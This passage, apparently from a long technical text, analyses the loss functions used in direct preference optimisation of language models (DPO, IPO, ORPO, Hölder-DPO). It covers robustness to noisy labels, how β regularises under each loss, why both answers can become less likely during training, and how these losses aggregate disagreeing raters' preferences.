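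The same algebra means that a symmetric loss also cancels real disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer A, the loss treats the other 40% as mistakes, so the reward gap grows without limit and only the order of the answers is preserved. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct order is enough for the trained model to earn a higher average reward than the reference model, but this is a weak guarantee.

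Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit more likely to win, and trained for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs. With no added flips, the logistic loss ranked 89.8% of test pairs correctly and the sigmoid loss 91.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, the logistic loss ranked 58.3% correctly, the sigmoid 68.8% and the ramp 70.8%. Symmetry alone does not explain these results. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is also symmetric, but it pulls equally hard on pairs at every gap, and it ranked only 77.7% correctly without added flips and 61.6% with 40% flipped.

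The effect was much smaller in language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass, which leaves little time to memorise wrong labels, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, fell from 60.3% to 55.5%, and the sigmoid loss's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic HH), DPO's fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid loss's from 85.8% to 82.1%. The sigmoid loss's lead widened with noise, but on UltraFeedback more than half of the 5.2-point lead at 40% was already there with no flipped labels. That initial lead could be due to errors already in the data or to using β = 0.1 for every loss, since the same β does not regularise different losses equally.

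Real errors are also not random. Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided bias, such as an annotator who leans towards a particular model's answers, is equivalent to random flipping once the two answers are shuffled. For the average loss, this holds only if the pairs each model wins are otherwise alike. If the annotator errs only when the favoured model should have lost, those pairs lose weight in training and the others don't. Nishimori and colleagues list errors that depend on the pair as an open problem. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests one such case by selectively flipping labels so that shorter answers win. Its method, which reduces the weight of pairs whose ordering is fragile, beat existing noise-tolerant methods both in this test and under random flips.

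Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from a stricter requirement, taken from robust statistics: the influence of a flipped pair on the trained weights should fall to zero as the pair becomes more extreme. They show that it stays bounded but does not vanish for DPO and three of its noise-tolerant variants, and that it is unbounded for IPO. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, meets the requirement. With q for the predicted probability of the recorded choice, it is

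−(1 + γ) q^γ + γ q^(1+γ)

At γ = 1 this equals (1 − q)² − 1, which is the Savage loss shifted by a constant. For general γ, the slope is −γ(1 + γ) q^γ (1 − q)². At the recommended γ = 2, the slope is the same at z and −z, so the loss is also symmetric and likewise doesn't capture how large the majority is.

Fujisawa and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the preference labels flipped. The average sentiment score was lowest with the Savage loss (γ = 1), at 0.898, compared with 0.942 at γ = 2 and 0.956 at γ = 6, among the settings they tried. With the same share of labels flipped in a multilingual chat dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model won 63.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 after training with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% after training with DPO. A 12-billion-parameter model won 64.7% with Hölder-DPO and 60.2% with DPO.

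Hölder-DPO can also flag suspect records, and it estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH are bad. That estimate is rough. In the film-review test, where the true share was 40%, the method's estimates ranged from 24% to 44% depending on γ, though it was nearly exact in a dialogue test. Many of the flagged records had a harmful request and two answers that both complied, so neither label would have been right. *PLC-DPO* (2026) similarly criticises noise-tolerant methods for mostly treating a pair as either clean or flipped and neglecting pairs that carry no preference.

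When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the flagged records, plain DPO on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. This favours cleaning the data over changing the loss, where cleaning is possible. But *PORT* (2026) points out that filtering with a reward model carries over that model's mistakes, and can discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens are at fault. Neither approach can distinguish an accidental mislabel from a rater's sincere disagreement with the majority, and a loss whose pull fades at large negative gaps discounts both.

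### What the same β means under different losses

In DPO and its relatives every pair starts at z = 0, because the model being trained is still identical to the reference. The left and right columns of the table only come into play once training has moved the model some distance. Tang and colleagues describe what happens before that with a Taylor expansion. Write ρ for the gap in log-ratios, so that z = βρ. For small ρ,

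f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βρ + ½ f″(0) β²ρ²

The first-order term rewards a larger gap in favour of the preferred answer. The second-order term penalises any gap, in either direction, and so keeps the model near the reference. Completing the square turns the sum into a multiple of (β′ρ − 1)², plus a constant, with

β′ = β × |f″(0)/f′(0)|

This is the squared loss with a different β. Near the reference, every smooth loss with some curvature at zero acts like IPO, and the ratio of curvature to slope determines how strongly the loss regularises.

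For the logistic loss, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4, so the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 0.5. The two derivatives are −2 and 2 for the squared loss and −1 and 1 for the exponential loss, so both ratios are 1.

| Loss | Ratio of curvature to slope at zero | β that matches DPO at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Savage | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probit | 0.80 | 0.063 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.05 |
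| Squared and truncated squared | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | 0 | none |
| Sigmoid | 0 | none |

For the losses that imply a link, the ratio is twice the slope of that link at zero. With a steep link, a small gap is enough to account for a 60% majority, so the model stays closer to the reference. The squared loss has twice the logistic ratio, which is why it needed only half of DPO's β to match DPO on nearly tied pairs. Copying β from a DPO run into an IPO run therefore halves the intended shift on such pairs, and a comparison between the two runs would partly measure that difference.

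The hinge and sigmoid losses have no curvature at zero, so no choice of β makes them match. The hinge loss pushes with constant force up to its corner at ρ = 1/β, so β sets where the push stops. The sigmoid loss has no corner and no second-order penalty.

Matching β at zero also doesn't make the losses agree in the tails. For the logistic loss, the second-order expansion around zero is accurate at z = 0.5, where it gives a slope of −0.375 and the true slope is −0.378. At z = 5, it gives +0.75 when the true slope is −0.007. The exponential loss has the same ratio of second to first derivative at zero as the squared loss, but in Tang and colleagues' runs with a large β, it drifted from the reference about as far as the logistic loss did.

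The second-order term also differs from the KL penalty in the original objective. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of ½ρ² averaged over answers the current model generates, whereas preference training averages over answers stored in the dataset. The two penalties change together near the reference but can differ further away, because training on stored pairs does not directly limit the probability of other answers.

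### Why both answers can become less likely

It would be natural to assume that widening a gap means making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The loss requires only that the difference between them grows. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what this does to each answer. Let a be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and b that of the rejected answer's. A small training step on a DPO-style loss moves the weights by c(a − b), where c is the learning rate times β times −f′(z). To first order,

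change in log P of the preferred answer = c(a·a − a·b)

change in log P of the rejected answer = c(a·b − b·b)

The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities changes by c times the squared length of a − b, so it never shrinks while c is positive. However, both log-probabilities can fall, or both can rise. For example, if a·a = 4, b·b = 9, a·b = 5 and c = 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.1 and the rejected answer's falls by 0.4, so the gap widens by 0.3. If a·b were larger than b·b but smaller than a·a, both would rise.

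The product a·b is large when the answers have much text in common. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred answer became less likely, and the drop was larger when the shared ending was longer. At the word where the answers differ, the update makes the preferred word more likely and the other less likely. At the later words, it raises the probability of a token after "Positive" and lowers that of the same token after "Negative", in nearly the same context. The upward push on a token weakens as its probability approaches 1, so the downward push is stronger if the shared words are already a little more likely after the preferred word.

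The shape of the loss enters these formulas only through c. Replacing the logistic loss with the hinge or Savage loss changes how far both answers move on a given pair, but it cannot make one rise and the other fall if both fell under the logistic loss. The squared loss reverses the sign of c once the gap passes 1, and then both answers in the example would rise while the gap narrowed. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove a more general version of the guarantee. When a comparison with a tiny weight is added to a dataset on which the model has reached a strict minimum, the gap for that comparison cannot shrink, though the individual scores may rise or fall. The proof covers the logistic loss but excludes IPO, because its squared loss can reverse the sign of c. The paper also reports that individual scores moved in the wrong direction in six Llama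 models.

Probabilities sum to one, so when both answers lose probability, other answers gain it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve the same objective while redistributing this probability very differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the missing normalisation of DPO's score. DPO is practical because β log Z cancels, but this also means that lowering both answers' scores by the same amount does not change the loss. The paper adds a regularising term to address this, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which the score derives, and neither changes the choice model.

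An older remedy, used by SLiC-HF and ORPO, adds a likelihood term for the preferred answer. In Yuan and colleagues' general formula, the step becomes d_w a − d_l b, and the extra term raises only d_w. In the example above, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely when d_w/d_l is between 1.25 and 1.8. Above 1.8, both become more likely.

Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is a problem depends on where the answer came from. The model should stay likely to produce a correct solution or a human demonstration, but if both answers came from a mediocre model, it may be better for probability to move to something else. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found that a higher likelihood for preferred answers did not reliably bring a higher win rate under the hinge, DPO or IPO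 losses, and that a slightly lower likelihood tended to go with more varied output.

### How ORPO's odds change the update

ORPO does alter the balance between the two answers, because it changes the score. With p for the typical probability per token, the score is log p − log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p). The gradient of the preference term, before weighting, is therefore

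−(1 − F(z)) × [ ∇log p_w/(1 − p_w) − ∇log p_l/(1 − p_l) ]

where w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The first factor is the ordinary logistic pull. The two denominators are new, and they magnify the update for whichever answer has the higher probability per token. (Hong and colleagues describe the magnification as happening at low probability, but their formula gives the reverse.) With p at 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the multipliers are 2 and 1.67. At 0.9 and 0.8 they are 10 and 5. If the preferred answer is the less likely of the two, the imbalance favours pushing the rejected answer down.

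All this depends on averaging over tokens. A hundred-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If the odds used this total, the multiplier would differ from 1 only in the thirty-first decimal place, and ORPO's preference term would be the logistic loss on raw log-probabilities. Even for ten tokens, the multiplier would be about 1.001.

Hong and colleagues chose odds over a plain probability ratio because odds give a wider gap for the same pair of probabilities, so a milder contrast is enough to make the logistic loss small. For two probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the difference in log-odds has a standard deviation of 2.57, compared with 1.41 for the difference in log-probabilities. Multiplying the log-probabilities by a β of about 1.8 would produce the same spread, but no constant can reproduce the steep rise in log-odds as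 p nears 1.

In practice, ORPO's fine-tuning term outweighs its odds term. At probabilities of 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the logistic pull is 0.4. With the preference weight λ at 0.1, the odds term adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08 to the push on the preferred answer's log p, while the fine-tuning term adds 1. The push against the rejected answer is 0.067, about 6% of the total push on the preferred one. By Yuan and colleagues' condition, the rejected answer therefore becomes less likely only if a·b (here for per-token averages) is below about 6% of b·b, which is hard to meet for two answers to the same prompt. Hong and colleagues observed rejected answers becoming less likely while preferred ones became more likely, but in a run with λ at 1, where the threshold at the same probabilities is 37%.

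## When every recorded judgement agrees

The flatmate record holds one rater's choice. If 75 of 100 raters would pick summary A, a dataset with one judgement per pair shows 100% agreement on A three times in four, and on B otherwise. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the aggregated choice. Nearly every training pair therefore looks unanimous. The best gaps for the logistic and squared losses differ most on unanimous pairs, where the best gap is infinite for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss.

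DPO's ideal shift in the log-ratio is the log-odds of the majority divided by β. For an 80% majority, raising β from 0.1 to 10 cuts the shift from 13.9 to 0.14. For a unanimous pair, the log-odds are infinite, so the shift stays infinite however large β is. The ideal model therefore gives the rejected answer zero probability, even under a strong penalty for departing from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues based their case against the logistic link on this difference between split and unanimous pairs.

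Real unanimity may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take a pair with a true rate of 0.8 and a correct gap of 1.39. Three independent judgements all favour the better answer 51% of the time, and five do so 33% of the time. A single judgement always looks unanimous, and one time in five it favours the worse answer.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for a whole dataset. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. Every gap is then infinite at the minimum of DPO's loss, whatever β is. Reaching that minimum requires only that the rejected answers have zero probability and the preferred ones more than zero, so a model can reach it while giving almost all its probability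 to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

### From preference probabilities to IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to a choice hidden in the standard objective. They write a more general one, in which the trained model produces an answer y, a fixed source supplies an alternative y′, and training maximises the average of

Ψ(probability that y beats y′) − τ log( P(y)/P_ref(y) )

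Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ is the price of leaving the reference model. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ over the alternatives y′. The objective is then the reinforcement-learning objective with g as the reward, and the same derivation as for DPO gives its best model:

P(y) = P_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

For any two answers, the gap in log-ratios, ρ, is therefore (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards r. The log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward of the alternatives. That average is the same for every y, so it is absorbed into the normalising constant Z. The best model is therefore the one that both reinforcement learning on r and DPO would produce.

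Written this way, the standard objective gives equal weight to raising a win probability from 50% to 60% and raising it from 99% to 99.33%, because each adds 0.41 to the log-odds. As the probability approaches 1, the log-odds grow without limit. Any bounded Ψ would avoid this, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues choose the simplest, the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) is then the average win rate of y, denoted w(y). Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, ρ cannot exceed 1/τ, whatever the data.

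It remains to find this model without reinforcement learning. At the optimum, ρ equals (w(y) − w(y′))/τ for every pair, so the best model minimises the average of

( ρ − [w(y) − w(y′)]/τ )²

The dataset does not contain average win rates. It contains single outcomes I, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, and IPO uses these instead:

( ρ − I/τ )²

For an individual pair this looks wrong. If two answers are equally good, the difference in their win rates is 0, but I averages one half. The errors cancel only over the whole distribution of pairs. Expanding both squares gives the same ρ² term, and the terms without ρ do not depend on the model, so the two losses can differ only in the average of ρ times the target. Write s(y) for log(P(y)/P_ref(y)), so that ρ = s(y) − s(y′). For a given y, the average of I over opponents is w(y). For a given y′, its average is the chance that y′ loses, 1 − w(y′).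 Hence

average of ρI = average of s(y)w(y) − average of s(y′)(1 − w(y′)) = average of (2w − 1)s

For the original target, the average win rate across all answers is one half, because each comparison has one winner. This gives

average of ρ[w(y) − w(y′)] = 2 × average of ws − average of s = average of (2w − 1)s

The two agree, so replacing win rates with single labels leaves the minimiser unchanged. The proof requires ρ to be a difference between two scores and both answers in a pair to be drawn independently from the same source. The result also depends on that source, because an answer's average win rate depends on its opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating the sampling of opponents as part of the IPO problem.

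Finally, each record counts twice, once with the winner listed first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. The two squares combine into one:

½(ρ − 1/τ)² + ½ρ² = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

This is the IPO loss with its finite target, 1/(2τ), or a score gap of 1 when β = 2τ.

### Three answers and three judgements

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a bandit problem, a setting with no prompt and a handful of possible answers. Their problem has three answers, a, b and c. The three recorded judgements are that a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c.

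The squared loss has a target of 1 for all three gaps, but they can't all equal 1 because the first two add up to the third. The loss is smallest when the gaps are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Average win rates give the same result. If comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win, the rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so neighbouring answers differ by 1/3 and their log-ratios differ by 1/(3τ). With a reference model that picks each answer a third of the time, the ideal probabilities are as follows.

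| τ | IPO: a | IPO: b | IPO: c | DPO: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 100% |

The logistic loss, by contrast, falls towards zero as all three gaps grow together, so a takes all the probability in the limit. In the experiments, which were repeated ten times, DPO had converged on always choosing a at every τ after 18,000 training steps, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large.

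Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, repeated the bandit with true preference rates instead of single outcomes. They gave the answers Bradley-Terry strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that a beats b two times in three. If the reference is uniform, DPO's ideal probabilities are then proportional to the strengths raised to the power 1/β, which gives 60%, 30% and 10% at β = 1, and 36%, 34% and 30% at β = 10. A larger β therefore pulls the model towards the reference again. Hu and colleagues prove that when all rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, varying β moves DPO's minimiser between the reference model and the single best answer. With one label per prompt, DPO's minimiser does not depend on the reference at any β, while IPO's still moves between the reference and the best answer.

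Two further examples from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO eliminates an answer, c, that never wins, which they consider the more common problem in real data. But their dataset contains no comparison involving c, so neither loss would change its score. The effect appears if the dataset also includes one comparison in which b beats c. DPO then drives c's probability to zero, while IPO at τ = 1 leaves it at 23%.

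The other example has four answers and win rates between 1% and 99%. In the reported results at τ = 0.1, IPO picks the answer with a 75% win rate against each of the others, while DPO picks one that has a 99% win rate against a single rival and loses to the other two. The logistic loss should not favour DPO's pick if all pairs are equally common. At the minimum of that loss, each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score, as under IPO. Sampling error or incomplete training more likely caused the reported difference than the link function did.

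### What limits the gap in practice

An infinite best gap matters only if training gets near it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that RLHF with a separate reward model usually does not, because the reward model underfits. It learns from the same unanimous pairs with the same logistic loss as DPO, so its best gaps are also infinite, but engineers regularise it, which keeps its learned gaps finite. The penalty for leaving the reference can then limit how far the model moves. A reward gap of 3 shifts the log-ratio by 30 at β = 0.1 and by 3 at β = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that whenever the logistic loss reaches its minimum at finite gaps, DPO and RLHF share the same ideal model, whether or not choices follow Bradley-Terry.

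Fisch and colleagues add this protection to direct alignment. They first train a reward model, then train the language model with a squared loss whose target for each pair is the reward model's score gap. This target is finite and varies from pair to pair. In summarisation tests with a deliberate bias towards shorter or longer answers, this distillation beat both DPO and IPO at most levels of bias.

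Early stopping is a simpler way to limit the gap. When plain gradient descent adjusts a single gap under the logistic loss, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. Adam reduces this slowdown by rescaling small gradients, which may be why DPO ran to the extreme in the bandit. Language model training usually stops much sooner. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, most of the smaller models reached their lowest validation loss after the first of five passes. At that point, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that its reference model ranked in the wrong order.

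β still has an influence under early stopping, because a score gap of z corresponds to a log-ratio shift of z/β. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) accept that implicit constraints such as early stopping and weight decay explain why DPO models still resemble their reference in practice. But they show that these constraints break the exact correspondence between DPO and reinforcement learning, since the derivation assumes unconstrained optimisation. Fisch and colleagues add that one stopping point cannot suit every pair. In their simplified model, the preferred answer loses probability fastest when the two answers are similar, so stopping early enough for those pairs leaves pairs with more distinct answers undertrained.

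Label smoothing changes the minimum itself while keeping the logistic link. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, and the loss becomes

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−z)) + ε log(1 + exp(z))

Label smoothing the logistic loss gives conservative DPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes as the most representative use of soft labels. On a unanimous pair, the smoothed loss has its minimum at z = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is ln 9, or about 2.2, when ε is 10%. At β = 0.1, this target corresponds to a log-ratio shift of 22. The squared loss has a target of 20 at β = 0.05, the value that matches DPO near the reference, so the two methods have nearly the same target on unanimous pairs.

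The smoothed logistic loss and the squared loss behave differently beyond the target. At a gap of 5, the smoothed logistic loss pulls the answers back together about a quarter as hard as it pushes a tied pair apart, and far more gently than the squared loss does. Smoothing also does less for IPO, where it moves the target from 1 to 1 − 2ε. Dividing β by 1 − 2ε has exactly the same effect.

The right amount of smoothing depends on how often a single label contradicts the majority view. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, for both human and AI annotators. If that noise is the rate of such contradictions, the right gaps lie between 0.41 and 1.39, and a target of 2.2 is still too high. Smoothing also shrinks gaps that were already right. When 80% of many judgements favour one answer, 10% smoothing lowers the best gap from 1.39 to 1.05.

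These replies weaken the case for replacing the logistic link, but not the narrower claim that β alone cannot regularise DPO if the model fits single labels exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise locates the difference between logistic and finite-margin losses in separable data, where a model can put every training pair in the recorded order. If the model has to give similar pairs similar gaps and their labels disagree, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite log-odds even without added regularisation.

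### One target for every pair

IPO's finite target is the same for every pair with a single label, even if 55% of people would prefer the first answer in one pair and 99% in another. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that this amplifies the training signal on close pairs and dampens it on clear ones. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites IPO as classification in which every pair has the same soft label. In the present notation that label is 73%, the logistic probability at a gap of 1. Smoothing the logistic loss by 27% would produce the same target, so label smoothing at a fixed rate is open to the same objection.

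How much this matters again depends on whether the model fits each label separately. If it gives the same gap to a hundred similar pairs, the squared loss has its minimum at a gap of 0.1 when 55 of the labels go one way, and at 0.98 when 99 do. Averaging over many labels can therefore recover differences in strength that single labels don't show, and the derivation of IPO relies on this. A model that memorises every pair loses this information under either loss.

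Several methods set a separate target for each pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* uses a reward model to estimate how strong each preference is. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) adjusts the margin for each pair and compares this adjustment to label smoothing. Like distillation, such methods need an estimate of preference strength from a source other than the pair's own label. A reward model can provide one only to the extent that it has generalised from the same kind of single judgements.

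The target also does not depend on how the reference model ordered the pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that IPO's loss can be zero while the trained model still favours the rejected answer. In the earlier example, training cut the rejected answer's lead in log-probability from 10 to 5. With τ at 0.1, that shift of 5 is exactly IPO's target, so the loss is zero although the rejected answer is still far more likely. Only a τ below 0.05 would reverse the order. The paper suggests a margin that depends on the reference model's log-ratio for each pair.

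This is a good reason not to treat a low loss as success, but it is not an argument against the squared loss in particular. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal model under the original reinforcement-learning objective also prefers the rejected answer whenever the reward gap divided by β is too small to overcome the reference model's error. In the same example with β at 0.1, a 60% majority justifies a shift of only 4.1, which leaves the pair in the wrong order, while an 80% majority justifies 13.9, which corrects it. DPO trained on a single label would eventually correct the order in both cases because its gap never stops growing, but if the label were mistaken, it would eventually adopt the wrong order for the same reason.

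When the true rates are strictly between 0 and 1, the exact minimum gives DPO and RLHF the same ideal model however the reference model ordered the pair, as the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues implies. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods pursue different objectives when the reference model is this inaccurate is therefore too strong at the exact minimum. The constraint they add, which pushes the model to rank preferred answers first, is best seen as a change of objective that gives up some closeness to the reference to get the right order.

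In the opposite case, the reference model is already right. Both DPO and IPO measure the model's gap from the reference, so on a unanimous pair they widen that gap even if the model already strongly favours the preferred answer. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any loss in a broad family containing both will, if it improves a model on prompts where the reference is poor, also move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Changing the link cannot remove this limit. The reinforcement-learning objective has it too, since its best model multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) wherever rewards differ, whether or not those probabilities needed correcting.

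## What a loss recovers when its choice model is wrong

If raters pick one summary over another 80% of the time, each rater may pick it with 80% probability, or 80% of raters may always pick it and the rest never. The win rate for a single pair is the same in both cases. Win rates among three or more answers can distinguish them, because groups with different tastes can produce win rates that no set of scores fits.

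Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when every group of annotators follows it. Suppose half the annotators score three answers at 6, 3 and 0, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The top answer then beats the middle one 73% of the time, as the middle one does the bottom one, and the top answer beats the bottom one 75% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched the two 73% rates would give the top answer an 88% chance of beating the bottom one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whose tastes such a fitted model describes a "mythical user".

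### The logistic loss matches average win rates

Write p_ij for the share of annotators who prefer answer i to answer j, and s_i for the score of answer i. Assume that training compares all pairs equally often and can set each score freely. The slope of the average logistic loss on the pair with respect to s_i is F(s_i − s_j) − p_ij, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum these slopes add up to zero over all opponents j, so

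sum over j of F(s_i − s_j) = sum over j of p_ij

The model's predicted total wins for each answer must be correct, even if its prediction for every pair is wrong. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. In voting theory, the average win rate is called the Borda score, after the eighteenth-century method of electing the candidate who does best against the others on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on chess tournaments. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof for reward models.

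The squared loss ranks answers in the same order but spaces them differently. Its best score gap between two answers is twice the difference in their average win rates, according to the derivation of IPO.

Suppose annotators rank a short, a medium and a long summary of the flatmate post. The 60% who want brevity rank them short, medium, long. The other 40% want every detail but dislike padding, and rank them medium, long, short.

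| Summary | Beats short | Beats medium | Beats long | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 63% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 30% |

A majority prefers the short summary to each of the others, but both losses rank the medium one first because it has the highest average win rate. The logistic model predicts that medium beats short 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. It also predicts that medium beats long 82% of the time, when the true figure is 100%, so the two errors cancel in medium's average win rate.

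Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and report the common criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Whether medium is the right choice here is a question of values, and the choice of loss determines the answer even if nobody considered the question.

The Borda result does not hold for every loss. The same argument works for a convex loss f if f(−z) − f(z) is proportional to z, which is true of the logistic and squared losses but not the exponential or hinge losses.

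| Best gap in the example | Medium over short | Short over long |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| Squared | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Exponential | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 0 | 1 |

The hinge ties short and medium. The exponential loss gives the Borda order here, but not always. Suppose B beats A 66% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. B has a slightly higher average win rate than A, so the logistic and squared losses rank it first, while the exponential loss puts A ahead by 0.06. The exponential loss gives more weight to pairs with large gaps, so A's near-certain win against C counts for more. The exponential and logistic losses can give different rankings only when choices do not follow Bradley-Terry.

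### Why the spacing matters

The order of the scores determines which answers become more likely relative to the reference model, and their spacing determines by how much. The ideal shift in the log-ratio is the score gap divided by β, so Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small error in the scores into a large shift in probability.

The next table gives the ideal shifts for two versions of the example. The group that wants detail makes up 40% of annotators in the first version, as before, and 1% in the second, which puts short first and medium second by average win rate. The values of β make the two losses agree on nearly tied pairs.

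| Group wanting detail | Log-ratio shift | Logistic, β = 0.1 | Squared, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Medium over short | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 40% | Short over long | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| 1% | Short over medium | 39.0 | 12.9 |
| 1% | Medium over long | 46.2 | 13.3 |

The logistic loss moves the model about three times as far as the squared loss on the near-consensus prompt, but only about as far on the divided prompt. Changing β cannot remove this difference, because training uses the same β for both prompts. Under the logistic loss, the shift between the top two answers is 13 times as large on the near-consensus prompt as on the divided one. Under the squared loss, it is about 5 times as large. If the model cannot adjust each prompt separately, this ratio also affects which prompts it fits less well when they conflict.

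### When some pairs appear more often than others

Preference datasets do not compare all pairs equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the logistic loss fits in that case. For a pair with true rate p and predicted rate q, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = a term without q + KL(p, q)

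where KL(p, q) is the divergence between a coin with probability p and one with probability q. Averaged over the data, each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears. The logistic loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates, with closeness measured mostly on the common pairs. If the true rates do follow Bradley-Terry, all the divergences can be zero at once and the weights do not affect the target. If they do not, the weights help to decide the answer.

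In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, medium leads short by 0.31 when all pairs are equally common. If the dataset compares short with medium twice as often as it compares either with long, short and medium tie. If it compares them ten times as often, short leads by 0.31, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. The squared loss produces a tie at the same ratio, since its conditions also balance wins against predicted wins pair by pair.

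Duplicates have a similar effect. The squared loss puts the short summary ahead of the medium one by 0.20 when the long summary is removed, but it puts the medium one ahead by 0.13 with one long summary and by 0.30 with two near-identical long ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many rewordings of one answer, so the number of copies may reflect the sampling more than the annotators' preferences. They describe a remedy that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, but the result depends on how one measures distance between answers.

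Pukdee and colleagues tested their account by training small neural networks on synthetic comparisons in two settings. The true win rates followed Bradley-Terry in the first setting but not in the second, and the closest Bradley-Terry model was the same in both. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores was 0.098 in the first setting and 0.073 in the second, so both networks were approaching the same target. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first setting and 6.6 in the second. More data improves the scores but cannot remove the error in win rates that comes from wrongly assuming Bradley-Terry.

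They also prove that the rates follow Bradley-Terry whenever the dataset's builder draws the chosen and rejected answers independently of each other for a given prompt. The score is then the log of the ratio of how often an answer is chosen to how often it is rejected. This condition depends on how the pairs were made, so it can fail for reasons unrelated to human psychology, for instance if someone produces each chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

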